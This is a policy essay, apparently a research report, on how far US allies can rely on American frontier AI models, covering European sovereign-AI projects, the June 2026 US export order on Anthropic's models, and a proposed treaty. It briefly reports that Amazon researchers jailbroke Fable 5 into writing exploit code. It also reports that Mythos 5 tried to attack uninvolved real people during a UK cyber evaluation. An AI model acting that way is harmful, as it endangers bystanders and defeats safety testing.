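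Shares in an American AI developer are a poor hedge against losing access to its models. An export ban would cut the developer's foreign sales and probably its share price, so the ally would lose money on its investment when it lost access to the model. Shares work better as a hedge against American AI companies continuing to serve the ally and taking over much of its economy.

### Would the leverage last?

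Caffarra thinks integration would leave Europe with less leverage than it has now. In her October essay, she calls it more dependency, "moved down a level from the cloud into the factory". A month later, in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, Caffarra (2026) argues that profits go to whichever side has more bargaining power, which depends on having alternatives. A manufacturer that has built its production around one company's model, running on computers the developer's partner owns, has none. A contract won't protect the manufacturer, because circumstances change and long-term contracts are almost never enforceable.

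She also doubts that the manufacturer's data would stay in Europe. To be useful, the model would need its trade secrets, customer contracts, prices and margins. She argues that European businesses made a similar mistake when they built on American search engines and app stores, believing that the platforms needed them and would treat them fairly, when in fact the app stores could set the terms because there were only two of them and two million apps.

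According to Caffarra, Leicht replies that American companies would lose by breaking the bargain, because they need European sites and want a share of industrial growth. This is true at the start, but less so once the data centres are running and the model has been adapted to the manufacturer's operations. A stronger reply is that a manufacturer can protect its alternatives. It can keep its data in a form that other models can use, refuse exclusive contracts, make Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete for its business, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback. Caffarra herself says open-weight models have significantly narrowed the gap with the American frontier, which makes it harder to argue that an integrated factory would have no alternative.

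Competition between American companies helps protect allies from high prices and bad terms, but not from Washington stopping all of them from selling. High switching costs don't solve this problem either, because most of the cost falls on the customer. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* predicts that AI will hold alliances together because leaving will be costly for decades once a country has built on American chips, cloud services and models. But if the relationship ends, the American company loses some revenue and perhaps a data centre, while the ally has to rebuild its digital infrastructure. Brookings more cautiously argues that middle powers shouldn't cut valuable partnerships or aim for self-sufficiency, but do need some capacity of their own.

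Leicht also acknowledges that the United States is trying to bring home the same industries it wants from its allies, and an ally that expects American demand to disappear won't invest in expanding supply. Close cooperation could even speed up the ally's replacement. If ASML helped to make its most advanced machines in America, the Netherlands might be giving away what made it indispensable. European firms have already experienced something similar in China, where companies that bought their machinery learned to make it and became competitors. Leicht expects deals to get harder as AI grows, because a government can negotiate quietly over 1 percent of the economy but will face much more political resistance over 20 percent.

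Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, objects that a model differs from the hardware allies have long bought from America. A supplier can cut off access to a model at once and the customer can't stockpile it, whereas a country that loses its supply of fighter jets can keep using the ones it has. Most allied leverage takes effect more slowly. If the Netherlands stopped exporting chip-making machines, existing factories would keep running and the shortage would build up over months or years. The United States could therefore win a short dispute even if a long one would hurt both sides.

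Leicht accepts that allies can't stockpile AI. His strategy relies on Washington foreseeing the later costs and choosing not to start the dispute, so American officials would have to plan further ahead than they seem to have done in June. An ally could reduce the difference in speed by bargaining for a copy of the weights in a data centre on its own soil, though developers would be reluctant to hand one over. An open-weight model would be weaker, but it is the closest thing to a stockpile that an ally can get without permission. Leicht told Reed that every strategy short of building a frontier model is a bet that something else will go right, and that a country wanting certainty would need its own AGI.

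## The case for building without the United States

Supporters of the third position want allies to pool their money, chips, energy and talent to build a frontier model, which Leicht's strategy does without. One of the most developed plans is *Building CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It proposes a European institution that would give leading researchers world-class resources and ask them to make trustworthy AI.

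The economic argument for pooling is that the best chips cost more than any one European company or country can afford. The Centre for Future Generations thinks existing EU programmes have been too small to compete because investment is split across the continent. Its safety argument is that nobody yet knows how to make frontier AI reliable, and the EU shouldn't leave that problem to foreign for-profit companies or rely on regulation alone. Allies that trained their own model would decide what went into it, how to test it and when to release it. This would give them more control than MacAskill's treaty would, but only over their own model.

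Sevenard and Cook report that the European Commission's July 2026 cybersecurity plan calls for Europe to develop its own general-purpose frontier AI.

### Three different aims

In December 2026, President Macron said Europe could win the AI race as he closed a conference about aircraft design, car testing and data centres. "Building our own AI" can mean at least three things, with very different costs.

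The most ambitious goal for allies building without the United States is a frontier model, one as good as the best American model on the day it is released. They would have to keep up with American spending year after year, because a frontier model soon becomes ordinary.

A fallback model can be well behind the frontier, as long as it is good enough to keep hospitals, ministries and companies working if American supply stops, as it did for two Anthropic models in June 2026. But it has to be ready beforehand, with chips to run it on and people who know how to use it.

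Industrial applications use AI in a product or a factory, whoever made the model. A carmaker, for example, can simulate crashes with a French model or an American one. Applications may well earn more than the other two, but they don't make a country less dependent, and Caffarra complains that they make it more dependent when the model is American.

### What exists and what is only proposed

By December 2026 governments and companies had started several projects, most of them European:

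| Project | Who is behind it | Money or computing power | Would it train a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUROPA | A consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, chosen by the European Commission | Up to 2.5% of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for a year | It aims to, but its resources look too small |
| Canada-EU Alliance for the Future | Canada and the EU | Canadian access to 12 European supercomputers | No |
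| European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) | Seven EU countries and private partners | Over €1 billion, plus computing time | No, it plans longer-term research |
| Franco-Dutch initiative | Eight European companies | About 30 further projects by other companies, worth over €3 billion | No, though it might supply the computing power for one |
| "CERN for AI" | Only a proposal | €30–35 billion over three years | Yes |

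EUROPA comes closest to a public frontier-model programme. Pala (2026), in *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*, reports that it will build an openly available model in all 24 official EU languages, with more than 400 billion parameters (model weights). Size is a poor guide to capability, although the Commission associates that size with the world's most advanced systems. Meta published a model with 405 billion parameters in July 2024, and it is now far behind the frontier. Training compute matters at least as much, and EUROPA's allocation, shown in the table and taken from aicentral's newsletter *Sovereign Compute*, is modest. The newsletter also points out that Europe has no backup if this one consortium fails. OpenEuroLLM, an older public project, trains open models on the same kind of public machines, but they have only 9 billion and 32 billion parameters. If EUROPA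 succeeds, Europe will probably have a useful fallback.

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched EFAI on 2 December 2026. According to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD and the German group Schwarz's computing arm, will provide €800 million over five years. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* adds that this includes computing time and engineering help as well as cash. A consortium of governments will own a non-profit laboratory, which will hire researchers and choose projects. The founders want it to research approaches beyond today's language models, such as models that predict how a physical scene will change after an action. Such research might eventually make the current approach obsolete, but it won't give a hospital a replacement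 if it loses access to its American model next year. The founders still have to choose a director and decide who may reuse the results, and they expect operations to start in the second quarter of 2027.

Some researchers think projects like these use CERN's name without following its method. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), the AI researchers Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens ask for a single centre with long-term public funding, because scattered investments in computing won't be enough. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* makes the same criticism and notes that CERN's scientists take what they learn back to their home countries. Concentrating the computing also has a technical advantage, because the chips in a large training run have to exchange results constantly. A million hours of chip time spread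 over several countries is therefore less useful than a million hours in one building.

The phrase "Airbus for AI" suggests a company rather than a laboratory. European governments backed Airbus to compete with American aircraft makers, and it had to sell planes to survive. AI has no comparable government-backed consortium. The closest equivalent is Mistral, in which ASML is a large shareholder.

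The Canada-EU alliance of 30 October 2026 is mainly about trade, minerals, energy and defence. The European Council's *Joint Statement* (2026) commits both sides to joint work on the technologies behind AI, including cloud services, computing power, data and models, but it doesn't announce a shared model. The Brussels Times' *Canada–EU pact targets resilience in supply chains, digital trade and LNG* reports that Canada is joining EuroHPC, which coordinates Europe's shared supercomputers. Arab News reports that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen would welcome other like-minded countries into the alliance, so it could eventually become a wider project.

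Canada is also putting up to C$1.6 billion (US$1.1 billion) into its own developer, Cohere, which is merging with Germany's Aleph Alpha. Cohere will in turn spend at least C$1.7 billion on computing infrastructure in Canada. The merger is an example of allies combining two small developers, but it also shows how quickly a German national champion can come under foreign control.

The Franco-Dutch initiative consists mostly of AI applications. Its members are Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Airbus and Mistral will work on low-emission aircraft, and BMW, Mistral and Siemens on models for designing and testing cars. The French presidency, which is promoting the initiative, says the companies' projects could add up to €150 billion a year to European GDP by 2030–2035. It gives only the top of the range.

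The important exception is a plan by Mistral and ASML to build European computing capacity for training advanced models. Digi24's *Opt giganți industriali se aliază pentru a câștiga cursa AI* describes it as a hyperscaler, a company that runs very large data centres and rents them out. The EU has a similar plan. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reported in July that the EU was inviting bids for seven very large AI data centres, called gigafactories. In 2025 the Commission described a gigafactory as having about 100,000 advanced chips. Seven of that size would be enough for a serious attempt at a strong model, but first somebody has to build them, fill them with chips and commit a large part of them to one training run.

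### Could allies afford the frontier?

The "CERN for AI" would cost up to about $13 billion a year. The five American companies in the Brookings forecast expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, an average of about $140 billion each. So Europe's most ambitious plan would cost less than a tenth as much per year as the average company expects to spend. EFAI's first billion euros equal about fourteen hours of the five companies' spending.

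This comparison somewhat overstates the gap. American companies spend much of the money on data centres that serve customers, and some of it on other businesses, while a laboratory only needs enough for research and training. But Leicht estimated that even a single allied frontier model would cost $500 billion, about thirteen times the think tank's whole three-year budget. If the largest training run does cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, as MacAskill expects, Leicht's figure is closer to what staying at the frontier would cost. The think tank's budget might be enough for a respectable position behind the frontier.

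Large European announcements also contain less new money than they seem to. When the EU presented a plan for €200 billion of AI investment in February 2025, it expected €150 billion from private investors. A spokesperson for the industry group DigitalEurope told Science|Business that none of the remaining €50 billion of public money was new. The private share also covered energy and companies that merely use AI.

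The seven EFAI countries plan to contribute 100 million hours of chip time a year, which equals about 11,400 chips running day and night. Mistral alone borrowed $830 million for a new data centre near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia processors, according to aicentral.

By a rough estimate, those hours could train one model just above California's legal threshold for a frontier model. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI since 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a training run typically gets perhaps 40 percent of that, so a hundred million hours gives about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. The total would be higher with chips newer than the H100 and lower with older ones. But the seven countries would have to devote a whole year's allocation on well-connected machines to that one training run, and leading developers have probably gone far beyond the threshold since California adopted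 it in 2025.

Nvidia and AMD are American, so a project without the United States would still need American chips and would depend on export permission while it was being built. The Franco-Dutch initiative includes a plan for European chip design, but those chips are for vehicles, aircraft, robots and defence systems, and wouldn't replace the ones that train large models. Dutch leverage over chip-making machines might deter an American cutoff, but it wouldn't produce a European substitute in time.

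Sevenard and Cook doubt that Europe could build fast enough even if it had the chips. They blame expensive energy, slow permits, political disputes over power supply, and salaries too low to attract the best researchers. They probably overemphasise the price of electricity, since the Carnegie modelling found that a year's delay costs a data centre more than a doubling of its power price would. The same finding suggests that slow permits and grid connections are a more serious problem.

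The United States could also punish allies for trying to build without it. President Trump suggested that Canada's closer relationship with the EU might be a "hostile act" and threatened tariffs on Europe, over an agreement that doesn't include a frontier model. Tobias Gehrke of the European Council on Foreign Relations told Arab News that Europe and Canada had no quick way to reduce their reliance on America, partly because of the risk of retaliation. In 1963, European governments decided against threatening to build a rival to the planned American communications satellite network, because their technology wasn't good enough. A threat to build may still be useful in negotiations over AI.

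### How far behind would allies be?

Mistral Large 4 scores 25 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. EUROPA or a new laboratory is unlikely to close that gap with its first model.

The Chinese result is more encouraging for allies. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, even though American export controls limit Chinese developers' access to the best chips. So a developer outside the United States can get much closer to the leading American models than Mistral has, and Europe's smaller budgets can't fully explain why it is behind.

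Allies could also adapt an open-weight model, which is far cheaper than training one from scratch. How well this works depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it put the average lag since 2023 at about three months. Both estimates are old for this field, and test scores can understate the real lag, because developers can tune a model to do well on public tests and American companies may use their best systems internally for months before selling them.

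How much a lag matters depends on whether a user needs a model that is good enough or one that is better than somebody else's. Most office work needs only a good enough model. If a model could summarise a contract or translate a letter well in June, it can still do so in December, and a ministry that uses it misses only the newer version's improvements. Suppose the newest model saves an employee six hours a week and the older one saves five. The employee then loses one hour a week by using the older model and six by using none.

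The loss is larger when the new model can do something the old one can't do at all. If only the newest model can run a company's accounts unsupervised, a firm with last year's model still has to pay an accountant. Firms that compete with American ones would notice this first.

Cyber defence depends on being better than an opponent. The European Commission warns in *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that attackers can use AI to find weaknesses and automate attacks. Suppose a new model finds flaws in a power company's software that earlier models missed. If attackers have this model and the company's defenders have one that is six months older, the attackers may have up to six months to exploit flaws the defenders can't see. One successful attack in that time could cost more than years of using slightly worse office software.

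Shared repairs reduce this disadvantage for common software. When GPT-6 Cyber finds a flaw in Firefox and Firefox's developers repair it, users in every country get the repair, including those who can't use the model. Allies would be most exposed in software that American testers have no reason to examine, such as a national health system's records or the controls of a particular power station. The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* reports that the Commission's plan includes measures to secure access to frontier systems as well as to develop European ones. That seems sensible, because a European model that arrives half a year late isn't a full substitute for this purpose.

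### Why a fallback might be enough

Cost is a much weaker objection to a fallback than to a frontier model. When its supply stops, a country loses the difference between the model it was using and the next best one it has. An adequate fallback removes most of that loss for ordinary work, as in the example of the employee who keeps five hours out of six. Bringing the fallback up to the frontier would save only the last hour, and would cost hundreds of billions of dollars if Leicht is right.

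A fallback can also be useful even if it never replaces the American supply. Washington gains less by threatening a cutoff if it knows that allied hospitals and tax offices would keep working. Allies could download an open-weight model today, check it for security problems and adapt it to their languages without waiting for EUROPA.

EFAI may not have enough computing power to run its model for everyone. Its planned computing time would give each inhabitant of the seven countries about 22 minutes on one chip per year. A chip can answer many people at once, so this would go further than it sounds, but AI agents that work on a task for hours use far more than a chatbot answering questions. A country with a good model could therefore still have to ration it. Domestic data centres matter at least as much to a fallback as the model does, and allies would have to buy the chips before a dispute,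 since the United States might stop selling those too.

An unused fallback would also deteriorate. To switch to it, companies that have built their work around Claude or GPT would need to adapt their software, retrain staff and check that the replacement made no dangerous mistakes. Governments could keep the fallback maintained and give its developer some income by always using it for part of their ordinary work. The Franco-Dutch declaration asks for more public purchasing of European technology, and maintaining a fallback may be one of the better reasons to agree. Taxpayers would, however, pay every year for a somewhat worse product as insurance.

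Even a well-maintained fallback fails where relative strength matters, above all in cyber defence and military work. It would also become less useful if AI progress sped up. A six-month lag matters little when models improve slowly, but in an intelligence explosion of the kind Forethought describes, it could be the difference between a helpful assistant and a system that does most of a research institute's work. The fallback could still handle routine tasks such as drafting letters, but the country with the frontier model would pull ahead in science, industry and weapons. Owning a fallback would also not give allies a say in how American companies build or release the more powerful models, which could affect allies even if they never used them.

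## How reliable access from the United States has been

Whether a fallback is worth its cost depends on how often access from the United States fails. Before 2026 this was mostly guesswork, because the US government had never publicly ordered a company to cut off foreigners' access to an AI model. In 2026, allies lost access to two models for almost three weeks, waited months for others, and regained some access by lobbying.

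### Who got Mythos first

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than most human specialists, so the company kept it off general sale and offered it through Project Glasswing, whose members could use it only to defend systems. Techzine reported that the project initially had over forty member organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation. Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* describes the early users as mainly American companies, banks and government agencies.

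Allies got very different levels of access. Anthropic let Britain's AI Security Institute test Mythos, while Germany's cyber agency could only discuss it with the company. In May three Japanese banks reportedly got access, which would have put them ahead of the German government.

The euro area's finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU governments all demanded access. According to The Next Web, they had learned that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use every day, and no European institution could see the findings. Their complaint was more serious than being unable to buy a new product, because people outside Europe knew about these flaws.

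The EU tried several kinds of pressure to get access to Mythos. Thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission in May, asking for access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Commission said its powers to enforce the EU's AI Act would begin in August and that it would use them if necessary. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI had meanwhile offered the EU one of its own new models. At the end of May Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, which would make it the first EU body to do so, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

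ENISA still couldn't use the model. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* explains that the EU first had to set up a secure way of connecting to it. The EU and Anthropic were also negotiating how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos. They hadn't finished when the US government intervened.

### The order of 12 June

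On 9 June Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale and gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent the company an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

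The order applied by nationality, so it covered a German engineer in San Francisco as well as one in Berlin, but not an American in Berlin. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company switched both models off for all customers, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available everywhere. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known American use of export control powers of this kind.

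The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets a model past its safeguards. The finding came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

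Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. If this is right, the order kept very little from foreign attackers that they couldn't have got elsewhere. But this account comes from the company whose product the government had just banned. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government said much less about its side of the case, and CNN was still describing the risks as undisclosed at the end of June.

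Allied governments apparently had no warning. Britain's institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before release, so it was probably as well placed as anyone outside the United States to judge how serious the jailbreak was. But its British staff were foreign nationals under the order, like any others. On 16 June, during the G7 summit, Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relayed a report that the administration would not make an exception for the other G7 countries.

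The United States first eased its restrictions on 26 June, but not for allied organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed an export licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted companies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic resumes limited Mythos 5 rollout after US eases restrictions* cites a source who put the list at more than 100 American companies and institutions. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, so a French engineer at an approved American bank could use Mythos 5 while the French government could not. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free-speech group, complained that nobody knew how the government had chosen the companies.

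Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Only the approved American organisations kept access to Mythos 5 while Anthropic and the government discussed access for other partners, at home and abroad.

To reach this point, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flags more harmless coding requests than before. When it blocks a request, the user gets an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. The dispute therefore made the product slightly less convenient for customers in every country.

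The company also made four commitments to the US government. It would give American officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, notify them quickly of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a shared voluntary standard for the industry. Anthropic describes these as partly a continuation of earlier work, so it isn't clear how far they were a condition for lifting the ban. None of them gives allied governments a right to test models or to hear about jailbreaks. Axios noted that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

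### GPT-5.6 and the use of requests

Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and released the model in stages, beginning on 26 June. At first the government checked customers one by one, according to Khaleej Times' *US allows limited access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he had no objection to extensive safety testing but didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

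Such a request may be harder for allies to deal with than an export order. It needs no licence or published reason, and because nobody has started using the model, no customer notices losing it. Allies can also find it hard to tell whom to complain to. CNN reported that even AI companies were confused about which agency was in charge, because the Anthropic ban came from the Commerce Department and the OpenAI request from the White House. Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review 30 days before release, but the government hadn't yet set up the process.

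The GPT-5.6 request also makes it harder to explain the June order as the result of a dispute between Anthropic and the administration. Anthropic was on bad terms with the administration after refusing to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had cancelled its contracts. This dispute may well have affected how abruptly the government acted. But within two weeks officials were also restricting OpenAI, which had no comparable dispute with them.

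### From July to November

After the ban, more organisations gained access to Mythos. Anthropic and the administration went ahead with an expansion of Glasswing that the company had said would add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* later put Glasswing's membership at about 200, including NATO.

In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which companies and other bodies could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which reproduces the CNBC report, also includes the White House's reply that it doesn't approve private companies' releases. Both accounts could be true if the companies submit their partner lists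 voluntarily and then follow the government's advice. Either way, an ally would in effect need both the company and Washington to agree.

Before NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that European allies were frustrated with Washington's changes of course but that the subject would hardly feature in the official programme. American agencies were already testing Mythos for cyber defence and espionage. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that allies could use any capability available to their adversaries if they moved first, though they could use Mythos only when Washington let them. The same month, a House of Commons committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies for access to technologies", as quoted in the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's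 most advanced AI*.

Britain's institute did have access to Mythos 5 in July. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that during one of the institute's cyber evaluations that month, the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Washington has some reason to be cautious about who handles such models, even if the June jailbreak was a poor reason for a ban.

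ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, for defensive use only. That was five months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model and about a hundred days after it made its offer. The export controls were in force for 18 of those days. They probably delayed access by more than that, because Mythos 5 remained limited to American organisations after the government lifted them. Negotiations over terms and security also took up much of the summer.

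OpenAI was far quicker to give ENISA access. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had it within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The agency had previously received GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Newman (2026) in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*. Both companies answer to the same government, so Washington can't be responsible for the whole difference between a week and five months. The AI Act's duties for the most powerful models had also become enforceable on 2 August, but the Commission hasn't said whether this helped ENISA get access. It also hasn't said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received, and a version with more safeguards would be less useful for finding flaws.

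Neither ENISA nor Britain got Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had just released to selected users. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, notes that Anthropic had never before left the British institute out of pre-release testing. The institute later wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had the model when it came out. According to press reports, Britain was left out because the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* attributes this to Politico, which cited two anonymous sources, one of them a senior American official. ENISA's quick access to GPT-6 Astra is consistent with this account, because it came only after OpenAI had released the model.

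Britain got the policy reversed within about a month. On 12 October its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited talks at the United Nations and a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* treats the change as a win for the British government. When asked how long the change would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

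His caution was reasonable, because the institute tests models under voluntary agreements with the developers. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that he didn't list all the models involved, so it isn't certain that they include Mythos 5.1. The institute did test Fable 5.2 before its release in November. Britain has secured a chance to study new models, but this doesn't let its hospitals or power companies use the restricted versions to protect themselves. ENISA's permission is closer to that kind of access, but it covers only one agency and one older version of Mythos.

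Washington also moved to tighten its control over American chips in foreign data centres. On 15 November the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access, which generally means renting the computing power of chips in somebody else's data centre. The rule would put obligations on operators outside the United States that hold advanced chips subject to American export law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the department had previously advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its export regulations. The rule builds on restrictions aimed mostly at Chinese companies, so allies aren't the main target, but the conditions on an allied data centre's chips could still change after it had bought them. The rule had not yet taken effect when the firm described it in mid-November.

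The British institute had Mythos months before ENISA did, but in September neither had the newest version:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | Over 40 organisations, mostly American, and Britain's institute for testing |
| May | Mythos Preview | Three Japanese banks as well, reportedly |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | The general public |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | A small number of Glasswing partners |
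| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers anywhere |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | Over 100 American organisations, including their foreign staff |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 | A small group of partners vetted by the US government |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | The general public again |
| 1 July | GPT-5.5-Cyber | The EU, among others |
| July | Mythos 5 | Approved American organisations, and Britain's institute for testing |
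| Early September | Mythos 5.1 | Organisations in the United States only |
| 10 September | Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra | ENISA, by the Commission's account |
| 12 October | Gemini 4 Argon | Britain's institute, for testing |
| November | Fable 5.2 | Britain's institute before release, then the general public |

### How much should the June order worry allies?

The order did little direct damage. It lasted 18 days, and customers could keep using Opus 4.8 and every other Claude model. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so hardly any hospitals or tax offices could have built systems that depended on it.

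The events of June don't show how Washington would treat a model that allied ministries had used for two years. A similar order against such a model would do far more harm, and officials might hesitate because that harm would be so visible. But they have shown that they can end access for every foreigner in one evening without publishing their evidence, and that the company will comply even when it thinks they have made a mistake.

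The order also affected Americans, which is reassuring because allies benefited from the domestic opposition without having to organise it. The order interrupted a product that Anthropic was offering to hundreds of millions of people, many of them presumably American voters and businesses, and it divided the president's own supporters. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, publicly warned that restricting access to the best models put the country's AI strategy at risk.

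But allies can't count on Americans losing access too next time. Americans lost it only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners at short notice. The 26 June list solved this for Mythos 5 by approving organisations instead of checking individuals, and American users got the model back first. If developers learn to verify the nationality of ordinary customers as well, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and few Americans would have a reason to object. Something similar already happened with Mythos 5.1. American organisations had the model while British testers didn't, and Britain had to lobby to restore its institute's access to new models.

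More allied organisations gained access to Mythos after the ban, and it matters that NATO and the EU agency ENISA are now among its users. The order more likely delayed these changes than caused them, because Anthropic had offered ENISA access before 12 June and had planned the larger expansion before the government lifted the ban. If CNBC's sources are right that the government now decides who is on the list, allied access is also less secure than it was in April.

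Events in 2026 suggest that allies can expect fairly steady access to ordinary commercial models but unreliable access to the newest restricted ones. An accountant in Lyon or Osaka lost little that year, but a cyber defender in the same city might have waited from April to September for a model that American banks already had, and then received the version before the latest. A fallback model would therefore help least as a substitute for the newest restricted models, which the United States has supplied least reliably.

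### Would a treaty right have changed the outcome?

A treaty right for allies to use American frontier models probably wouldn't have kept Fable 5 running on the night of June 12, 2026. Anthropic would still have obeyed its own government first, leaving the allies to complain afterwards. The government justified the order on grounds of national security, and many trade agreements let a country suspend its obligations for that reason. If the treaty had included the same exception, the government could have argued that it was entitled to suspend the allies' access.

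Even an exemption for allied citizens might not have helped. If the order had exempted, say, Britons and Japanese as well as Americans, Anthropic would still have had to check every user's nationality at once, and would presumably have switched the model off for everyone. A treaty would have to deal with this problem in advance, for example by listing institutions that keep their access during a dispute. The June list of American organisations shows that this is practical. If allied banks, power companies and cyber agencies had been on a similar list, they could have regained access to Mythos 5 by 26 June at the latest.

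A duty to consult might also have shortened the ban. Britain's institute had worked on Fable's safeguards and could have told American officials within days whether the Amazon technique was dangerous. Anthropic's own tests, if accurate, suggest the institute would have said it wasn't. The US government could have ignored the advice, but it would have had to explain its evidence to someone outside the dispute, which it didn't have to do in June.

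A written American promise to let the British institute test each new model before release would probably have mattered most in September. The White House used a private request that month to keep Mythos 5.1 from the institute's testers, and Britain had only voluntary agreements with companies to rely on. If the promise had existed, American officials would have had to break it openly or claim an exception. They might still have done so for a model they considered dangerous enough, but Britain could have cited an obligation from the first day instead of spending a month persuading Washington to restore an arrangement that had existed for years.

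A treaty could have settled the questions that take longer to resolve for the EU before any model existed, such as how ENISA connects securely and what Anthropic may see of European systems. The Commission and ENISA are now drawing up their own plan for this, with a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. They can build the platform without American permission, and it should remove one cause of delay for the next model, but Anthropic and Washington would still have to agree to provide that model.

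## Whether membership would deliver the technology

A treaty right would have helped allies in 2026 only if it had specified who kept access and to which models. MacAskill's draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI" is more concrete than most plans for a joint project, but it is vague on this point.

### What the draft treaty promises

The draft appended to MacAskill's proposal for Forethought would let non-members in good standing buy API access to the models that the project chooses to open up, and trade for products that AI has developed. A non-member is in good standing if it hasn't attacked members or trained very large models without permission. Members would get the same access, plus a share of the profits in proportion to their investment, influence over decisions, and the ability to buy frontier chips.

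A member has no stronger right to the models themselves than a cooperative outsider. Germany might invest tens of billions of dollars and Brazil nothing, and both could buy the same service. The treaty text sets no price for anyone, although MacAskill's summary describes outsiders' access as cheap.

The draft doesn't entitle members to use a model before its release, to hold a usable copy of the weights, or to reserve a share of the project's computing power. The project owns the models. Deploying a model, releasing its weights, and passing the intellectual property to a private company are all major decisions, which need two thirds of the votes. Members might well vote themselves generous access, but they would have to win those votes after paying to join. The price of access and the division of computing capacity aren't on the list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently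 decide both with its own majority.

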